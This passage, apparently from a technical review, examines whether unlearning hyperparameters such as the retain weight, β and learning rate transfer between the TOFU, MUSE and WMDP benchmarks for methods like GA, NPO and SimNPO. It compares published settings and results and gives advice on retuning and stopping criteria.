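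- *Equal push*: the forget loss changes the model about as strongly on the new forget set as on the old one.
- *Equal closeness*: the retain data resemble the forget data to the same degree.
- *Equal fit*: the original model predicts the retain text about as well in both cases.
- *Same target*: the developer counts the same outcome as success.

Settings tuned on one task would carry over to another if the two tasks matched in four ways. The retain weight λ balances the forget and retain gradients. If the forget loss pushed equally hard in both tasks and the model fit the retained data equally well, the gradients would have similar sizes. If the forget data were also equally close to the retained data, the angle between the gradients would be similar, so training would follow much the same path. With the same unlearning target, the developer would also want to stop at the same point. If any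 of these conditions fails, the old settings may still work, but there is no reason to expect them to.

### How hard the forget loss pushes

In TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the forget text through fine-tuning just before unlearning, while WMDP starts from an off-the-shelf model, as Dorna and colleagues point out. This affects the initial push of gradient ascent (GA), which is 2(1 − p) on a forget token of probability p. The push starts at 0.02 on text the model can recite (p = 0.99) and at 1.8 where p is 0.1, a plausible value for a biology paper.

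What matters is the size of this push relative to the retain gradient. On TOFU the model can recite both sets, so with cross-entropy the two gradients start out small together. They don't stay that way. By the time p has fallen to 0.01, the forget push has grown about a hundredfold, to 1.98, while the retain push stays small for as long as the model still recites the retained answers. On WMDP the forget push is close to its maximum from the first step. A λ tuned on TOFU therefore has to cope with a balance that shifts during training, and a λ tuned on WMDP much less so. (This counts the push token by token. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel in the weights, so the real ratios will differ.)

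To isolate the effect of memorisation, Fan and colleagues split TOFU's 5% forget set in half and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the retain set plus one half, so the model had memorised that half and never seen the other. They then unlearned both halves in a single run. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.47 on the unseen half and 0.00 on the memorised half, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both.

The gap comes from NPO's gradient weight, which shrinks as a text's probability falls below its original value. Memorised text starts with a high probability, so it has to fall further. Suppose the original model has a loss of 0.05 per token on a 50-token answer, and a model that never saw the answer would have a loss of 1.5. The log-probability must then drop by about 72, and by then the weight at β = 0.1 is only about 0.001. An NPO setting that removes weakly learned text can therefore leave well-learned text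 in place.

The best β for NPO also depends on text length. With β = 0.1 and a log-ratio summed over tokens, NPO's weight falls to a tenth once the whole text's log-probability has dropped by about 29. At that point, each token in a 50-token TOFU answer is on average a little over half as probable as before, while each token in a 2,048-token passage has lost only 1.4% of its probability, so no single β could suit both. The mismatch differs in practice because the TOFU and MUSE implementations of NPO use different formulations, so the same β has a different effect in each.

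SimNPO avoids the length problem but has another, because its weight does not compare the current model with the original. The weight is 2p^β / (1 + p^β), where p is now the typical probability of a token in the forget text.

| Typical token probability | Weight at β = 2.5 | Weight at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, memorised answers | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.1, unfamiliar technical text | 0.006 | 0.33 |

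A β of 2.5 is normal for TOFU, but on technical text that the model never memorised, it would switch off the forget loss almost completely before training began.

In Wang and colleagues' GRU experiments, the damage came quickly on the other two benchmarks. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, every method scored zero on knowledge memory after one epoch, while a retrained model scores 28.9. On WMDP, 20 steps of GA with retain cross-entropy at a low learning rate reduced MMLU to 25.9, about the level of guessing.

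### How close the retain data are

The benchmarks' standard retain sets range from questions in the same format about other invented authors (TOFU) to unrelated encyclopedia text (WMDP). Wang and colleagues add that TOFU's retain set is a biased sample, because the developer also wants to preserve the humanities, the sciences and general knowledge, not just what the model knows about other authors. A λ tuned to protect the other authors on TOFU has therefore been tuned on the knowledge that is easiest to preserve.

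There is some evidence that the forget and retain sets are harder to tell apart on MUSE than on TOFU. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, wanted providers to be able to show users that a deletion had happened. They measured how much unlearning changed the model's predictions on each example's correct answer, for instance how far its log-probability fell, and scored each method by how often a random forget example changed more than a random retained one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and they gave extra training to any method below 0.95. On TOFU, usually three of their eleven methods needed it. On MUSE they gave it to all eleven, which means every method had scored below 0.95 if they applied the same rule there.

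In real requests, the distance between the text to be forgotten and the text to be retained varies even within one purpose. A novelist's other books are closer to the book named in a copyright complaint than a cookbook is. For hazardous knowledge, the nearest text is ordinary biology, which the developer wants the model to keep. Regularizing on general text protects knowledge of biology poorly, as the multiple-choice tests in the previous section showed.

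### How well the original model fits the retain text

Cross-entropy on retained data has an extra push towards the exact words of the retain text that KL to the original model lacks. This push is small on TOFU, where the original model can nearly recite the retain set, and large on general web text, which models fit much more loosely. It is proportional to the retain weight λ. At λ = 5, its absolute values summed over the logits come to 0.2 where the original model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.98, and 9 where it gives 0.1.

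A finding on TOFU that the choice of penalty hardly matters doesn't carry over to WMDP. The penalty weight λ doesn't carry over cleanly either, because a large λ with cross-entropy mostly holds the model in place on TOFU, but on general text it also trains the model to imitate that text.

The released MUSE models learned the articles and novels as raw text, not as questions and answers. Tiwary and colleagues, following Dorna and colleagues, therefore first fine-tuned these models on question-and-answer pairs from both the forget and retain sets. This makes MUSE more like TOFU, so settings from their MUSE runs may not suit the original benchmark.

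Real privacy requests probably resemble TOFU less than their shared purpose suggests. The model probably can't recite the biography of a person who appears on one Wikipedia page, and it can't recite the rest of Wikipedia either. In both respects, such a request may be closer to WMDP.

### What counts as success

Each purpose has its own end point, and λ largely decides where training ends up.

| Purpose | What the developer wants | Usual measure | Effect of forgetting too much |
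|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A model that resembles one that never saw the data | Forget quality on TOFU, privacy leakage on MUSE | Fails, because abnormally high loss reveals the removal |
| Copyright | No long passages reproduced word for word | Verbatim memory on MUSE | Passes, at a cost in utility |
| Hazardous knowledge | Wrong answers to dangerous questions, general ability intact | Accuracy on WMDP and MMLU | Passes, at a cost in utility |

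Of the three tasks, only privacy has a target that a developer can overshoot by making the model forget too much. For copyright and hazardous knowledge, more forgetting is acceptable until it damages something else. On MUSE's news articles, NPO with cross-entropy on retained data would satisfy a publisher but fail a privacy test. No single λ could be best for both a copyright request and a privacy request, even with identical data.

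A limit on utility loss is easier to carry between benchmarks than a forgetting target. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) searched the settings of every method on both TOFU and WMDP, discarded any checkpoint with less than 95% of the original model's utility, and kept the remaining one that had forgotten most. This rule works on any benchmark with a utility score, but it isn't equally strict on all of them. Zephyr-7B scores about 58 on MMLU and guessing scores 25, so losing 5% of the score means losing about 9% of the model's margin over guessing.

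The rule also shows how little gradient ascent (GA) achieves when it isn't allowed to do much damage. With low-rank adaptation and retain cross-entropy, GA lowered Zephyr's accuracy on biosecurity questions only from 64.7 to 58.0. On TOFU's 10% task, Llama-2-7B's log-scaled forget quality (zero is best) rose from −16.9 to −13.8, still very far from a retrained model.

### Settings that researchers have published

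Three of the papers report settings for GA or NPO on all three benchmarks. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent. The table gives the settings for full fine-tuning with retain cross-entropy. A range means that the researchers searched over those values.

| Benchmark and usual retain data | Paper | λ | Learning rate | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, other invented authors | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ (Llama-2-7B) | 5 epochs |
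| | Fan and colleagues, NPO only | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 epochs, up to 20 on the 5% task |
| | Yang and colleagues | 1, 2 or 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 epochs |
| MUSE, fan wiki or other news | Wang and colleagues, books only | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 epoch |
| | Fan and colleagues, NPO only | As in *MUSE*, apparently 1 | As in *MUSE* | Best epoch |
| | Yang and colleagues | 1, 2 or 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Best of 10 epochs |
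| WMDP, general text | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 steps |
| | Fan and colleagues, NPO only | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 125 steps |
| | Yang and colleagues | 1, 2 or 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 125 steps |

Two entries in the table need a caveat. Wang and colleagues say only that λ is typically 1. Yang and colleagues put λ on the retain loss in their main formula, but their appendix calls it the forget weight and gives values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The table follows the appendix and converts these values to retain weights. If λ is the retain weight instead, the range would be 0.2 to 1, and the strongest retain penalty they tried would be five times weaker.

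Comparing these runs by epochs is misleading because the forget sets differ in size. At a batch size of 32, five epochs take about 31 steps on TOFU's 5% task and 62 on its 10% task, while one epoch on the novels takes about 17. Wang and colleagues' three training lengths (5 epochs, 1 epoch and 20 steps) are therefore much closer in steps than they appear.

The learning rate also matters. Under AdamW, the learning rate times the number of steps roughly caps how far any weight can move. For Wang and colleagues, this cap is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ on TOFU's 10% task, 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the novels and 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ on WMDP. Fan and colleagues also have a lower cap on WMDP, between a quarter and a half of their TOFU value. Warm-up and decay lower all of these somewhat. Two of the three groups thus independently chose settings that allow less movement on WMDP, which fits the stronger initial push there.

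Fan and colleagues change λ, the regularizer's weight, between tasks, while Wang and colleagues keep it at 1 throughout. For NPO, Fan and colleagues raise it from around 1 on TOFU to 5 on WMDP. For their own method, SimNPO, they search 0.05 to 0.25 on TOFU and MUSE, then fix λ at 5 on WMDP, which is 20 to 100 times as high.

These are the values researchers used, which are not necessarily optimal. Fan and colleagues fixed λ on WMDP without a search. They also found no public NPO code for that benchmark and adapted their TOFU code. Others may have used 1 because earlier papers did.

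Tiwary and colleagues didn't use WMDP, but their appendix lists settings for eleven methods on TOFU and MUSE. Six methods have the same settings on both. GA with a retain term keeps λ = 1, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and seven epochs. NPO keeps λ = 1 and β = 0.1, but its learning rate drops from 5 × 10⁻⁵ on TOFU to 3 × 10⁻⁵ on MUSE. SimNPO changes most among the likelihood-based methods. On MUSE, its λ drops from 0.5 to 0.1, its β from 2.5 to 0.7, and its learning rate to a fifth of the TOFU value. Fan and colleagues also search lower values of β on MUSE (0.5 to 1) than on TOFU (1.5 to 5.5). RMU, which works on internal activations, uses a learning rate 100 times as high on MUSE as on TOFU.

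### What happens when a tuned setting moves

Yang and colleagues address the transfer of settings most directly. They argue that tuned settings don't carry over between datasets or models, so repeated tuning is a large part of the work of unlearning. They tune each method with seven runs on TOFU, carry the best configuration to MUSE and WMDP, and allow five more tuning runs on each.

Their tuning score on TOFU combines extraction strength on the forget and retain sets:

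deviation = 100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

Lower is better. A model that has forgotten everything scores 100, and so does one that remembers everything.

The starting point wasn't good, at least for GA. On TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-3B, the best of seven GA runs with retain cross-entropy had a deviation of 83.6. Extraction strength was 0.08 on the forget set, but only 0.17 on the retained authors. A language model graded the unlearned model's answers to the forget questions for fluency, relevance and accuracy, and gave them 0.05 out of 10. In Yang and colleagues' examples, the model trained with GA answers with strings of punctuation.

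The next table shows results for the carried-over settings after the further tuning. The memory score combines MUSE's verbatim and knowledge memory, and WMDP accuracy combines the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions.

| Measure | Original | GA, carried and retuned | GA, blended | NPO, carried and retuned | NPO, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy | 52.8 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
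| MMLU | 58.5 | 44.4 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.2 |
| Books, memory | 81.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Books, utility | 67.0 | 28.6 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 42.9 |
| News, memory | 60.7 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 29.4 | 24.8 |
| News, utility | 54.3 | 28.3 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 37.6 |

Settings carried between tasks still produced good forgetting, but they considerably reduced the model's general performance. Gradient ascent removed 42% of the model's above-chance MMLU score on the WMDP task, 57% of its utility on the novels and 48% on the news articles. Negative preference optimization removed 25%, 44% and 36%, respectively.

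We can't tell how much of this is due to carrying settings over, because Yang and colleagues report neither results with the unchanged TOFU setting nor a search from scratch on the new benchmarks. They say that starting from carried-over settings generally makes it more efficient to find suitable ones, but the six runs they used on a new benchmark are only one fewer than the seven on TOFU.

Results from Abitante and colleagues suggest that a wider search would have recovered a good deal of utility on the novels. GA with cross-entropy kept a utility of 68.7 in their experiments, which covered a much wider range of retain weights, against 28.6 for Yang and colleagues, who tried weights (λ) only up to 5. The two groups' code and other settings also differ, so the 40-point gap can't all be attributed to λ. Still, a search centred on an old setting can easily miss an optimum far from it.

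Yang and colleagues propose blending weights instead of tuning further. They train two unlearned models with different random seeds, then search for the best mixture of these and the original model. On TOFU's 10% task, this lowered GA's deviation from 83.6 to 25.2 and raised extraction strength on retained data from 0.17 to 0.75. In the table above, it regained 5 to 6 points of utility for GA and 1 to 6 for NPO, with about 60% less computation than the six tuning runs.

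Their analysis explains when blending helps. Near an ideal unlearned model, they approximate the squared deviation by a bowl. On the straight line from the original model towards an unlearned one, the best point leaves this fraction of the original model's excess error:

1 − cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between the change that unlearning made and the change it should have made, with each direction weighted by how much it affects the score. If cos θ is 0.8, the blend removes 64% of the excess. If it is 0.1, as in a run that mostly damaged the model, the blend removes 1% and is little better than the original model.

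Blending also helps only if the unlearned model has gone too far in a useful direction, since it can't add forgetting that neither run achieved. A developer who carries a setting to a new task and plans to blend should therefore prefer one that is slightly too aggressive, because a slightly too cautious setting would still require another run.

Yang and colleagues treat a lower memory score as always better, which suits copyright tasks but not privacy tasks. Lee and colleagues' numbers imply that a retrained model would have a memory score of about 23 on books and 28 on news. Every unlearned model in the table scores well below that on books. On news, blending moved NPO's score from slightly above the retrained model's to slightly below it.

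### Freezing a setting and measuring the loss

The cleanest test would be to tune on one corpus, apply the same setting to another, and compare the result with that of the best setting found on the second corpus. Yang and colleagues don't do this, and neither do the other papers that list settings for several benchmarks. Tiwary and colleagues come close by reusing six methods' settings unchanged on MUSE, but they list only one setting per method, so there is no version tuned on MUSE to compare with.

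Xiao and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent test in their work on low-rank unlearning, though for a setting other than a retain weight. Their method starts the trainable matrices in directions where the model is active on forget text and largely inactive on retain text. A balance parameter between 0 and 1 sets how heavily activity on retain text counts against a direction. They varied this parameter on both benchmarks and kept everything else fixed.

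| Balance parameter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, log-scaled forget quality (higher is better) | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity accuracy (lower is better) | 38.2 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 42.6 | 40.6 |

The best value is 0.3 on both TOFU and WMDP, but the match may be chance. TOFU hardly distinguishes 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a different random seed could have put any of them first. Carrying over 0.1 or 0.5 would have made the WMDP result six to eight points worse. A flat optimum on one corpus gives little guidance for another where the same parameter matters more. The rank of the matrices transferred better. The best rank on TOFU, 32, was half a point worse on WMDP than the best rank there, 16.

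Wang, Han and colleagues swept λ on TOFU's 5% and 10% forgetting tasks. Cross-entropy's best weight on the 5% task was 4, but on the 10% task that weight left about three times as much of the forget set in the model as λ = 2 did. KL's best weight was 10 on both tasks. Either result could be due to chance. But if cross-entropy's best weight can change when the forget set doubles, it is hard to be confident that it would stay the same when the subject changes from invented authors to virology.

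The best method can also change with the task and the model. In the GRU experiments on Llama-2-7B, GA and its weighted variant did best on TOFU's 5% task, while NPO, with or without retain cross-entropy, did best on the 10% task. On Phi-1.5, weighted GA and NPO did best. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen models over-unlearned more than Llama models of similar size under the same settings.

### What to carry over and what to tune again

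The procedure for choosing settings carries over between tasks better than the values themselves. A developer can decide on the acceptable loss of general ability before training, as Xiao and colleagues do, and apply that limit to every task. If the measure of ability is a multiple-choice exam, it makes sense to count the loss in points above guessing. Saving a checkpoint at every epoch also works for every task and takes no extra training. Yang and colleagues found on TOFU that the training loss kept moving steadily while the balance of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse, so the loss curve doesn't show when to stop.

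Search ranges carry over reasonably well, but only if the new code averages or sums the losses in the same way as the original. Every full fine-tuning run in the table of settings used a learning rate between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the low end is the natural place to start on text the model never memorised. For λ, the published ranges are probably too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and extending the range whenever the best value lies at either end, would have covered the best settings for both penalties in the TOFU sweeps.

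For each task, the developer has to retune λ, the learning rate together with the number of steps, and β for NPO or SimNPO within those ranges. β needs particular care when the new forget text is much longer than the old or much less familiar to the model. Each task also needs a new retain set, because the retain set has to protect whatever is closest to the new forget set. A change of model is also a reason to repeat the search, even if the data stay the same.

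The test for when to stop unlearning depends on the purpose. For a privacy request, there is usually no retrained model to compare against, but the developer can collect similar text that the model has never seen and stop when the loss on the forget text is about the same as on the unseen text. For copyright, the developer can prompt the model with the openings of protected passages and measure how much of each continuation matches the original, while checking utility separately. For hazardous knowledge, the developer should test the model on questions that were not used in tuning, and on harmless questions about neighbouring subjects, such as the biology that a medical user needs.
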